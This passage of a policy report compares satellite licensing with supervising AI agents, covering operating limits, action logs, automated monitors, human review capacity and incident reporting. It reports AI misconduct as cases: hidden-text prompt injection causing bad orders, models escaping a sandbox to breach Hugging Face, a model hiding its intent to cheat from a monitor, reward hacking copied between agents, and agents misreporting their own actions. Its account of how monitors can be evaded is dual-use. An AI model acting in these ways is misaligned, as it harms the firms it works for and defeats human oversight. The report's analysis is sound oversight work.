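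FCC staff look closely only at the parts of an application that fall outside the envelope or raise a listed issue, such as foreign ownership or frequencies that the government also uses. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 2 The New Licensing Assembly Line*, the FCC has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then normally opens it to public comment for 15 days. If the FCC has not acted within 60 days after comments close, it must tell the applicant specifically why.

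A company can get a licence before it has written its debris mitigation plan, the document that explains how it will avoid collisions and dispose of the satellite. It certifies that the finished system will comply, and files the plan at least six months before the satellite is attached to a rocket. NASA objected that problems found so late are harder to fix in the design. The FCC replied that only applicants who certify that they will meet every standard criterion can file late, so they will have to design to those criteria anyway, and that none may launch until it has approved the plan. Requiring approval before launch protects other operators from a bad plan, but it does not fully answer NASA's objection, because a company that has nearly finished building a satellite will press hard for approval.

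Most licences will last 20 years. Under the old rules, they lasted 15 years for most satellites and six for small ones. The think tank TechFreedom feared that a longer term for satellites in high, fixed positions would lead to more "zombie" satellites that no longer respond to commands. The FCC answered that operators retire satellites for engineering reasons, regardless of when the licence expires, and that annual fees discourage them from keeping useless ones. An operator may also request a shorter term.

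The American design is faster and more predictable, and it lets officials concentrate on unusual cases, but they lose first-hand knowledge of the ordinary ones. A false or careless certification can go unnoticed until something fails in orbit, and the FCC declined a proposal for periodic compliance reviews. It did keep one sensible safeguard, under which an applicant with a history of anomalies or broken rules loses the presumption and has to show that its new system deserves approval.

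The envelope also has to anticipate the hazards. If the FCC overlooked one in 2026, a system can satisfy every certification and still be dangerous. The FCC can amend the rules during the 20-year term, and existing licensees generally have to follow the new version. But somebody has to notice the hazard first, and under this design fewer officials will be reading the files in which it might appear.

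Part 100 did not take effect when it was adopted. According to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), most of it takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and some sections take effect only after a further White House review. The order requires the FCC's Space Bureau to announce the date. As of early December 2026, neither the publication nor an announcement had been found, so it is unclear whether any of Part 100 applies yet.

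For AI agents, a standard envelope of operating conditions is the more practical starting point because it can cover thousands of similar deployments. The British method suits the few deployments that fall outside that envelope, and British reporting plans would fill the largest gap in the American design. Agents change too often for either country's licence term to suit them.

### What AI law already requires

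The AI Act is the only one of four prominent AI laws to place duties on companies that merely use an AI system, but it would require little of the purchasing firm. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as "high-risk" ones, to which most of its duties apply. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the administration of justice. The list does not cover buying printer paper, though it would cover the firm's use of the same model to sort job applications.

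The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

The three American state laws concern developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It mainly addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act sets the same revenue threshold, according to the payments news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which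 the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Whom it reaches | Before release | After release | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the system and those that use it | Risk management, technical documents, assessment against the Act | Suppliers monitor the system; users arrange human oversight and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
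| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation; risk assessment for the most capable models | Continued risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Published safety framework | Incident reports | January 2027 |
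| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Duties similar to New York's | Independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

None of these laws limits what the purchasing agent may spend or which files it may open, or sets how long the firm must keep its action log. The firm still has to obey ordinary contract and privacy law, and the developer's safety work may make the underlying model more reliable. But the leak of the stationer's invoice described earlier would fall far short of a catastrophe as the state laws define it, and would not involve a use on the EU's high-risk list.

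Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the Act's design. Its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible have distinct roles. An agent that gains access to the accounts system six months after release breaks all three assumptions. Extending the high-risk list would bring more agents under the Act's duties, but those duties would still depend on a description written before release. Conditions on daily operation would address the problem more directly.

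### Model conditions for the purchasing agent

The conditions below would fit on a page. They assume that the firm spends about $1,200 a month on supplies, in a dozen orders averaging $100 each, and that the office manager gets a summary of the agent's purchases at the end of each day.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may read the stock list, browse the websites of up to 12 approved suppliers, email those suppliers, pay with one card and save invoices to one folder. It may not open the accounts system, staff files or anyone else's mailbox. |
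| Sub-agents | It may run up to five at a time, and they may only read supplier websites. |
| Spending | Without approval, it may spend up to $200 per order and $400 per day. Orders to one supplier within 24 hours count as one. All purchases together may not exceed $2,000 a month. |
| Human approval | It must ask before placing an order over $200, buying from a new supplier, buying anything the firm cannot return, starting a subscription, changing how it pays a supplier, or sending any document except its own order. A request lapses after two working days without an answer. |
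| Records | The firm keeps the full action log for 12 months, where the agent cannot alter it. It keeps entries about a dispute until the dispute is over. |
| Review before a change | The manager reviews these conditions before the agent gets a new tool, new data or a higher limit. Before a new version of the model takes over, it must repeat 20 past orders in a test. |
| Review after an event | The manager pauses the agent and reviews it after any unapproved payment or disclosure. A review without a pause follows three refused requests in 30 days, monthly spending 50% above the average of the previous three months, or 12 months without a review. |

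The tool list protects other people's information. An agent that cannot open the accounts system cannot leak the invoices in it, even if a dishonest seller hides instructions on a product page, but someone at the firm still has to match invoices to payments. Twelve suppliers are enough for comparing prices and few enough for the manager to check each one beforehand. An approved supplier's website may still carry hidden instructions in listings from outside sellers, so the sub-agents, which do much of the reading, can't send email or make payments.

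The order limit is twice the usual order, so most purchases go through without delay. The daily limit depends on how much the firm could lose before anyone notices, which is roughly the limit multiplied by the number of working days between checks. With daily summaries, that loss is $400. If the manager ignores them for a week, it is $2,000, and the monthly limit then stops further losses. Counting orders to one supplier together prevents the agent from splitting a $350 purchase into two that each pass. The card company and the agent software should enforce these limits, because a limit only in the agent's instructions may fail when a web page gives the agent different instructions.

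An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount supports hard limits of this kind. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved since, and two offices are a small sample. Still, good results in one office did not carry over to the next, and a supervising agent did not prevent the losses. Requiring a person to approve any order over $200 would probably have stopped the console purchase.

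The agent needs approval for acts that are expensive, hard to undo or likely to affect someone outside the firm. These should produce perhaps three requests a month. If the manager had to approve every order, he or she would soon approve them without checking. Unanswered requests lapse, because a late delivery of paper does little harm. For an agent that orders medicine, a delay could be worse than a mistake, so an unanswered request should pass to a second person.

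Twelve months of logs cover a full accounting year, during which the firm or a supplier is likely to notice a wrong payment. The AI Act's minimum for users of high-risk systems will be six months, which could end before the annual accounts are ready. Storage costs almost nothing at this scale. Privacy is the argument against keeping logs longer, since they contain messages from suppliers' staff who never agreed to a permanent record.

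Some review triggers are changes the firm chooses, and others are problems it discovers. A new model version needs only a short test, because updates are frequent and most are harmless. Access to new data needs a fresh decision, because it can change the worst thing the agent can do. The trigger levels for refused requests and higher spending are guesses that the firm should correct after a few months. A school, for instance, would legitimately exceed the spending trigger every September when it reopens.

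### Licensing and its lighter alternatives

An individual licence is the strongest way to make these conditions binding. The supervisor sees the plan before any harm occurs, can refuse it or add conditions, and can later withdraw the licence. Licensing delays deployment, but the delay is worth it for an agent that controls a hospital's equipment or runs payroll for hundreds of companies.

Individual licensing is not practical for agents that buy office supplies. If 100,000 firms applied and each application took an official ten hours, the work would take a million hours, or about 600 full-time officials for a year. Many agents would have changed before their licences arrived. Officials under pressure would probably approve applications they had barely read.

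Registration is much cheaper, and the supervisor learns whom to contact and roughly what the agents can do. Its defenders can fairly argue that nobody yet knows enough about agents to write good rules, and that a register would help to build that knowledge. But a firm could register an agent with no spending limit and full access to the firm's accounts, and it would not be breaking any rule until something went wrong.

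With a class permission, the supervisor publishes standard conditions for one kind of agent, and anyone who stays within them may operate without applying. This is a simpler version of the FCC's envelope, with no form to file. It suits large numbers of similar, low-risk deployments and lets a small firm see in advance whether it may operate. But the supervisor may never hear of an operator that ignores the conditions.

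The FCC issues blanket licences for satellite terminals, the small dishes and portable units that customers use at home or on the move. One company holds a licence for all the terminals on its network. It does not have to control each device physically, but it must control the network and be able to cut off transmissions. A company that hosts purchasing agents for thousands of customers could hold a similar permission. It would build the standard limits into its software and be able to stop any agent that exceeded them, and the supervisor would deal with one host instead of thousands of small firms. This is only a partial solution, because a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no such host and would have to meet the conditions itself.

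Contracts can impose the same limits without new law. The agent's host can cap spending in its terms of service, and a card company can block certain kinds of seller. Both can change their rules within days and enforce them automatically. But they write those rules to protect themselves and their customers, and the stationer whose invoice leaked has no contract with either. A host competing for business may also drop a limit that customers find annoying.

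Insurers have a stronger interest in preventing harm to outsiders, at least where the policy covers it. An insurer can charge less for an agent with tight limits and refuse to cover one without logs. Insurance also makes it more likely that victims are paid. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, so they may exclude AI agents or charge too much. They also have little reason to prevent harm that nobody can claim for, or damage above the policy's maximum.

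The British satellite licence requires the operator to carry insurance up to a stated amount. It also limits the operator's liability, but the operator can lose that limit if it causes damage by breaking a licence condition. A legislator could offer firms the same terms for their AI agents, which would give them a financial reason to follow the conditions even when no official is watching. But a victim whose losses exceeded the limit would bear the rest unless the state agreed to pay it.

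A class permission is the best default for purchasing agents and similar low-risk uses, with hosts building the conditions into their software. Operators above the registration threshold should also file an entry and follow a reporting plan, and agents that could cause death, serious injury or very large losses should need an individual licence. It is reasonable to argue that even a class permission is unnecessary while losses are small and the victim can find the firm, because courts can already make firms pay for the harm their agents cause. That argument is much weaker when the firm cannot pay, or when nobody kept the log that would show what happened.

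## Monitoring agents while they run

Some of the purchasing agent's conditions are enforced without anyone watching. If the agent tries to spend more than $400 in a day, for example, the card company refuses the payment. But suppose an outside seller on an approved supplier's website hides an instruction in a listing, and the agent starts ordering toner for a printer the firm does not own. Each order costs $190, just under the $200 that would need approval. With ordinary purchases at $1,200 a month, the agent could place four such orders before the $2,000 monthly limit stopped it. The office manager might or might not notice the toner in the daily summary. To catch the first order reliably, a person or a program has to watch what the agent is doing.

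### How closely regulators watch satellites

Britain's routine check is light. The UK Civil Aviation Authority emails satellite operators a health form once a year, and the operator marks the state of each subsystem red, amber or green. Reporting on smaller components is optional. Operators also send in their liability insurance policy each time they renew it. The regulator cites Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty as the main reason for these checks. The form takes both sides very little effort, but if a thruster fails a week after the operator returns the form, the next one is almost a year away.

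American operators will have to supply much fresher information once the new Part 100 rules apply. The FCC will require them to file ephemeris data, meaning a satellite's current and predicted positions, with an organisation that tracks objects in space. For now it encourages but does not require them to file every eight hours for satellites below 2,000 kilometres and every 24 hours for those above. NASA had asked it to require at least three filings a day for satellites at or below 500 kilometres. The company Manifest Space proposed one every second below 4,000 kilometres, which the FCC thought some systems would struggle to provide.

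No company that commented on the rule flatly opposed sharing, probably because each needs to know where the others' satellites are. The FCC also encourages operators to share how uncertain each position is and to report when a satellite can no longer manoeuvre. Each operator must name a contact for avoiding collisions.

Both arrangements rely on the operator, whereas independent tracking does not. The US military and several private companies follow objects in orbit by radar and telescope, and they can detect a satellite even if its operator has stopped answering emails. However, they may take hours to notice a small manoeuvre, and a radar track does not show that a battery is failing, which the British form might.

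| Method | What the supervisor learns about a satellite | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly health form | The operator's own rating of each subsystem | A yearly rating of the model, permissions, log and monitor | The agent may change the next day |
| Shared ephemeris data | Position and planned path, several times a day | An automatic summary of current permissions, spending and refused requests | Operators gain little from sharing it |
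| Independent tracking | Actual position, without the operator's help | Records held by card companies, suppliers and model developers | Each holds only a fragment |

A yearly form for agents would be easy to write. The firm might mark its log amber if the log had gaps, or human approval red if the person responsible had left. The answers would soon be out of date, but the form would at least show that somebody still looked after the agent.

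An agent has no position to report, so the equivalent of a satellite's ephemeris data would be a summary that the agent's software sends automatically. This could list the model version, the tools the agent can use, the money it has spent and which of its requests were refused. Weekly reports would be enough for an agent that orders office supplies, while an operator whose agents run payroll for other companies might report every hour. Getting firms to send these reports would be harder than designing them, because a firm gains very little by telling others what its agent is allowed to spend, whereas a satellite operator shares its satellite's position partly because a collision would destroy the satellite.

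Independent tracking is the hardest of the three to reproduce, because an agent's email looks like any other email. The card company sees only the amounts, the supplier sees only the orders, and the developer sees only the model's inputs and outputs, if the firm rents the model. Some agent software now adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that websites can recognise them. But an operator that wants to hide its agent can leave the signature out, just as a pilot can switch off an aircraft's transponder, so signatures don't provide the independent tracking that radar does.

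To detect agents without any cooperation, a government would have to inspect internet traffic in general, including people's private messages, and would still find it hard to tell which traffic came from agents. That is far too much surveillance for preventing problems like bad toner orders. Supervisors will therefore depend mainly on operators' records, supplemented by records from the businesses their agents deal with.

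### What an action log has to hold

Those records are useful only if someone can reconstruct what happened from them. A good log of the first toner order would contain the following.

| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and identity | 10:42:07, purchasing agent, acting on a report from sub-agent 3 | Puts events in order and leads back to the operator |
| Versions | The model, instructions and permissions in force at that moment | Lets an investigator rerun the situation |
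| Input | The full text of the listing, including text invisible to people | Shows what prompted the order |
| Tool call | Two toner cartridges, $190, with the exact details sent to the supplier | Shows what the agent actually did |
| Approval | None needed below $200 | Shows whether a person was involved, and who |
| Result | Supplier accepted, card charged, $610 left this month | Separates attempts from completed actions |

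Operators will be most tempted to leave the input out of the log, because web pages take up far more space than orders. Without it, an investigator can see that the agent bought toner but not why, and by then the seller may have removed the hidden text from the page. The log should also include attempts that failed or that the software blocked. An agent that tries and fails to open the accounts system five times has done no damage, but the manager should know.

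The harness software should write the log, not the model, because an agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), developers described a gap between what agents report doing and what they do. One developer estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong and said it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

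Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an investigator who doesn't know where to start, but this reasoning is poor proof and may be getting worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how useful the model's written reasoning is for monitoring, compared with earlier models. A rule that required logging only the reasoning would lose value with such a model, while a record of inputs, tool calls and results would remain useful.

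### From a log entry to a human decision

The first check of the log uses fixed rules, which take so little computing that they can be applied to every action. Ordinary software compares the amount, the supplier and the day's total with the firm's conditions. The toner order meets all of them.

An automated monitor, usually another language model, then reads the entry. It receives the action, the steps before it and the firm's conditions. It returns a score, perhaps from 0 to 100, for how likely the action is to be harmful or to break those conditions, with a short reason. Here it might return 85 because the cartridge fits no printer on the stock list and the listing contains text addressed to purchasing agents. If the firm's threshold is 70, the monitor flags the order. A lower threshold would catch more bad orders but would also flag more good ones.

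A flagged action that the firm can't undo, such as a payment it can't recover, should wait until a person has reviewed it, but an order the firm can cancel may go ahead in the meantime. The reviewer needs to see the original listing and the preceding steps as well as the monitor's reason, since the monitor may have misinterpreted them. The reviewer then records whether the action was harmless, a mistake or a breach of the conditions, and the firm uses these decisions to adjust the threshold.

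A monitor built on a language model can be misled by the same hidden text as the agent it watches. It can also accept the agent's explanation too readily. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to read the logs of a serious incident at the AI company OpenAI, it noticed that its analysis model often adopted the agent's point of view.

OpenAI disclosed that incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes the monitoring the company now uses, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer is a set of activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for telling patterns while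 it works. The next three layers are a model that reviews conversations and tool use, an agent that investigates transcripts and system records, and a further automated investigation.

OpenAI's monitoring system covers all internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it also covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Some customers' use is monitored too.

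When OpenAI ran a simulation of the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape. That was more than 30 hours before the real agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already knew what had happened when it ran the simulation, so a live case from September is better evidence. In that case, a model found a way onto the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

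Eighteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes a day but far too slow to stop a payment that takes two seconds, so the purchasing firm needs its spending limits as well as a monitor. The firm also could not copy OpenAI's system in full, because activation probes need access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model does not have. For such probes to protect ordinary users, developers and hosts will have to run them.

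A monitor can also become less reliable when developers use its findings to train the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that passed their monitor. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. A supervisor that relies on a developer's monitor should therefore ask whether the developer also trains the model to pass it.

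### How much people can review

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a large company runs 5,000 agents, each taking 400 actions a day, and 20 of those 2 million daily actions are harmful.

| Method | Staff time per day | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|
| People review every action, at 20 seconds each | About 11,100 hours | 20 a day, if reviewers recognise them all |
| People review a random 1% | About 111 hours | One every five days, on average |
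| A monitor catches 95%, with 0.1% false alarms, and people spend five minutes on each flag | About 168 hours | 19 a day |

Reviewing everything would take nearly 1,400 people on eight-hour shifts, which would defeat the purpose of using agents. Fourteen people could review the 1% sample, but they would find only about one in every 100 harmful actions.

The monitor does much better, but most of its flags are false alarms. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, but there are almost 2 million of those a day, so only 19 of its roughly 2,000 daily flags are real. Reviewing them would take 21 people, each of whom would see roughly 95 false alarms and one real case a day. It is difficult to stay alert under those conditions, so the company would do well to review the flags with the most money or danger at stake first.

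The burden on a small firm is much lighter. With one agent taking 400 actions a day, the office manager would deal with about two false alarms in a working week.

All of this depends on the false-alarm rate. At 5%, the same monitor would raise about 100,000 flags a day, too many for people to review properly. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) found that at a 5% false-alarm rate, the best AI auditors caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities. That rate applies to whole transcripts rather than single actions, so it isn't directly comparable with the illustration. If each agent produced one transcript a day, there would be about 250 false alarms a day, but a person could need two hours to read each flagged transcript.

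Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet good enough where an operator must catch almost every case. This is a reason to require approval before an agent that orders medicine takes risky actions, even if a monitor is in place. For an agent that orders office supplies, missing one bad order in five is tolerable as long as the spending limits hold.

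Even with a monitor in place, it is worth having a person read a random sample of a few hundred ordinary actions, because that person may notice something the monitor's designers didn't think to look for.

Investigations also bring computing costs. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident involved about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to analyse the evidence. Few public supervisors could pay that much for each case. Hall and Thompson also report that METR warned its readers that it might not have caught every error.

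People who work with agents already limit how much they review. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning the work jointly with the agent, watching it while it ran, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning as it worked, and those who did only glanced at it. They were more likely to notice that a task was taking unusually long.

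One reason, Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize, is that the developers had split their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. Intervening also tended not to work. One developer found that once an agent went off track, it would not get back on, so the only remedy was to stop it and start again with better instructions.

Reviewing the finished work was more common but tiring. The developers understood the code less well because they had not written it, and each correction could bring changes elsewhere that they had to read again. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or that the code was correct if it passed its tests. One still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use.

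The study is small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. But the participants were experienced users with good tools, and an office manager with other things to do is unlikely to watch an agent more closely than they did. If a rule required a person to monitor an agent in real time, the person assigned to do it would probably not watch the screen.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

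The illustration treated the 20 harmful actions as unrelated. That may be wrong when agents can read each other's work. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

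Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this increase to a sentence that only the teams had received, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

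Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect. Once the file showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated as well, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be true. The label may act as permission, and the teammate's code supplies a method that works.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and let through only 1 of 172 cheats, a better record than that of the monitor in the illustration. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat, though nearly all the cheats shown were labelled "rejected". In another experiment, telling agents in a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

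Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

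Warnings reduced cheating. When the honest agents in a network posted messages about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two. A warning had much less effect once the file had marked a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it.

These numbers won't carry over directly to agents that buy paper. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. And when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. But the experiments do establish that the same model can behave well alone and badly in a group, which a test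 of single agents before release would miss.

Suppose the company with 5,000 agents lets them share notes on past purchases. One agent discovers that it can avoid asking for approval by splitting a $350 order between two suppliers, and the notes record both halves as accepted. Other agents read the notes and do the same. A monitor that scores each order separately may flag none of them, because each is a normal order for less than $200.

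To catch this, the company has to log what its agents read from each other and look for the same unusual step across many of them. If ten agents all begin splitting orders in one afternoon, a person should look into it, even if no single order scores above the threshold. After confirming a breach, the company should remove it from the shared notes and post a warning in its place, because Vaid found that a "rejected" label was not enough. It also has to act quickly, and a 1% sample that finds one harmful action every five days would probably be too slow.

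### Human oversight and post-market monitoring in EU law

The EU's AI Act includes two duties that resemble continuing supervision. Neither is in force yet, and both cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to the purchasing agent.

Both the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it have a duty of human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The supplier must also help them avoid trusting the system too readily. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions.

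When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other uses, the Act does not set how many decisions a person must look at, or how soon. A company could appoint one well-trained person to oversee 5,000 agents and argue that it had complied. Given the review arithmetic, a better measure may be whether the company has enough people to deal with the flags its monitor raises.

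For post-market monitoring, the supplier must collect and analyse data, from users or other sources, on how the system performs throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. Vaid's results give suppliers a good reason to take that clause seriously, although its wording lets them decide when it is relevant.

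*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem this duty addresses as a split between knowledge and control. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not what customers will do with it, while customers know how they use the model but may not know how it fails, sometimes because the developer keeps that confidential. Under the Act, suppliers receive information about users' experience, and their instructions must describe the system's known limits. This exchange works less well when a risk arises only from the combination of a model, a harness and a customer's tools, because nobody knows of the risk until the system is running.

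Reed and colleagues also argue that supervision after the event is no longer an effective way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously. This is true of fast and permanent harm, which limits and approvals have to prevent beforehand, but not of all harm. The firm could still have prevented most of the toner orders by reviewing the first one.

### What the operator sees and what the supervisor sees

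The operator should do the detailed monitoring because it knows what the agent is for, can tell a strange order from a sensible one, and can act at once. The supervisor should make sure the operator monitors properly and look for problems that no single operator could notice.

| Who | Sees routinely | Sees after an incident or on a justified request |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Flagged actions and a sample of others | The full log |
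| Host or developer | Activity on its own service, and the results of any probes it runs | Extracts from the operator's log |
| Supervisor | Permissions, number of actions and flags, time taken to review them | Extracts about the incident, and the monitor's settings |
| Supplier or other outsider | The order or message, with a reference to the operator | Entries about its own dealings with the agent |

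The case for giving the supervisor more is that an operator could monitor badly and report that all was well. A supervisor with live access to every log could check for itself. But if it took in the logs of 1,000 companies like the one in the illustration, it would receive records of 2 billion actions a day. It would have to run its own monitor over them and then deal with about 2 million flags, knowing far less than the operators about what each action was for. A store of that size would also be very attractive to thieves.

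Privacy supports the same conclusion. The purchasing agent's log contains emails from suppliers' staff, who never agreed to let a government read them. It also records the office manager's working day, including which requests the manager approved and how quickly. The firm can reduce the intrusion by masking card numbers and keeping the text of messages in a separate encrypted store. Most reviews would need only the times, amounts and tool calls. Anyone who opened the text would have to give a reason, which the system would record. The monitor itself would still have to read each message before the software locks it away, because an instruction hidden in an email is visible only in the text.

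Companies will also want to protect trade secrets. A log reveals the prices a firm pays and the instructions it has written for its agent, which a competitor could copy. Developers have a stronger claim to keep their monitors' thresholds and probes confidential, since publishing them would help people avoid detection. These concerns justify limiting what a supervisor routinely collects and what it may publish, but they do not justify withholding the information from a supervisor that is legally bound to keep it secret.

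By combining summary figures from many firms, a supervisor can spot a fraud that looks like a minor oddity to each firm. If 300 small firms each report one blocked payment to the same seller in one week, the supervisor can recognize the pattern and warn other firms. This works only if the firms report in a common format and include the seller's name. A yearly form would be far too slow, but an automatic weekly summary would be just about adequate.

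A few agents justify closer monitoring because they could cause death, serious injury or very large losses. An individual licence could require the operator of such an agent to send the supervisor each serious alarm as it occurs, with the name of the person dealing with it. Each licensee would then send perhaps a handful of messages a month, which a small staff could read.

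## Reporting incidents and routine safety data

When a monitor flags a bad order, the operator may be the only one who knows. The person harmed, other firms whose agents read the same web page, and the supervisor also need to know, though not all in the same detail or equally soon. An urgent notice helps people limit the damage from one event, and periodic statistics show whether such events are becoming more common. Someone also has to be reachable at once, because a phone call may stop the harm while the operator is still drafting the notice.

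### What satellite operators report

If two satellites are due to pass dangerously close in six hours, their operators must quickly agree which one will move. Once the FCC's new rules apply, every operator will have to name a contact for collision avoidance before it begins operating. NASA and several companies, including SpaceX, had asked that this contact be available day and night and able to make operational decisions. The FCC agreed to require a contact but did not mention availability at night in its explanation of the rule. It also proposed that operators correct outdated contact details within 48 hours. Companies objected that two days could fall entirely on a weekend, and the FCC kept the existing limit, which allows operators to leave outdated details on file for up to 10 days.

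The same rules require operators of satellites outside the high, fixed orbits to file a safety report every 1 January and 1 July. The report covers close approaches to other objects, satellites that the operator has taken out of service or decided not to deploy further, and re-entries into the atmosphere. Some companies argued that this would duplicate the position data they already share. The FCC replied that position data may not show which manoeuvres were made to avoid a collision, or how many satellites have re-entered in total.

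NASA wanted the reports to show whether operators were keeping to their debris mitigation plans. It suggested asking about high-risk events, released debris, end-of-life work and the quality of shared position data, in a more standard format. NASA acknowledged that this would significantly increase reporting and that the FCC might need to exempt some operators. The FCC declined to adopt the changes for now because of the burden, but asked for further comment. For large constellations, NASA had the better case, since their operators could automate most of the work. A count of satellites taken out of service shows how many failed, but not whether the operator disposed of them as planned.

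A report every six months is too slow for an accident. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Working with the regulator as a licensee under The Space Industry Act* (2024) describes Britain's separate duty to report an "occurrence" in writing within 72 hours of the licensee becoming aware of it. For a satellite, this means any collision, any event that creates debris, and any incident that could lead to a failure, a loss of control or a risk to other objects if nobody corrected it. This includes near misses and incidents during preparations. For launches, the Department for Transport's *Guidance on Duties for All Licensees under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2021) gives a similarly broad definition, which includes any "fortuitous or unexpected event" that could result in an accident if left alone.

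The regulator compares each report with earlier ones and looks for trends. If a navigation system failed during a launch, for example, the regulator could ask all other launch operators to confirm within seven days whether they planned to use the same system. Such warnings would be even more useful for AI agents, since thousands of them may run on one model and share its faults.

Licensees file occurrence reports in addition to the routine information in their reporting plans, which are a licence condition. When several licensees take part in one launch, each must send its own information and can't refer to another's filing. A supervisor of agents could likewise require separate reports from an operator, its host and the developer, and compare them.

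### Who must report an AI incident

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The supplier, to a national authority; a company using the system must alert the supplier, then the authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | No |
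| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No |
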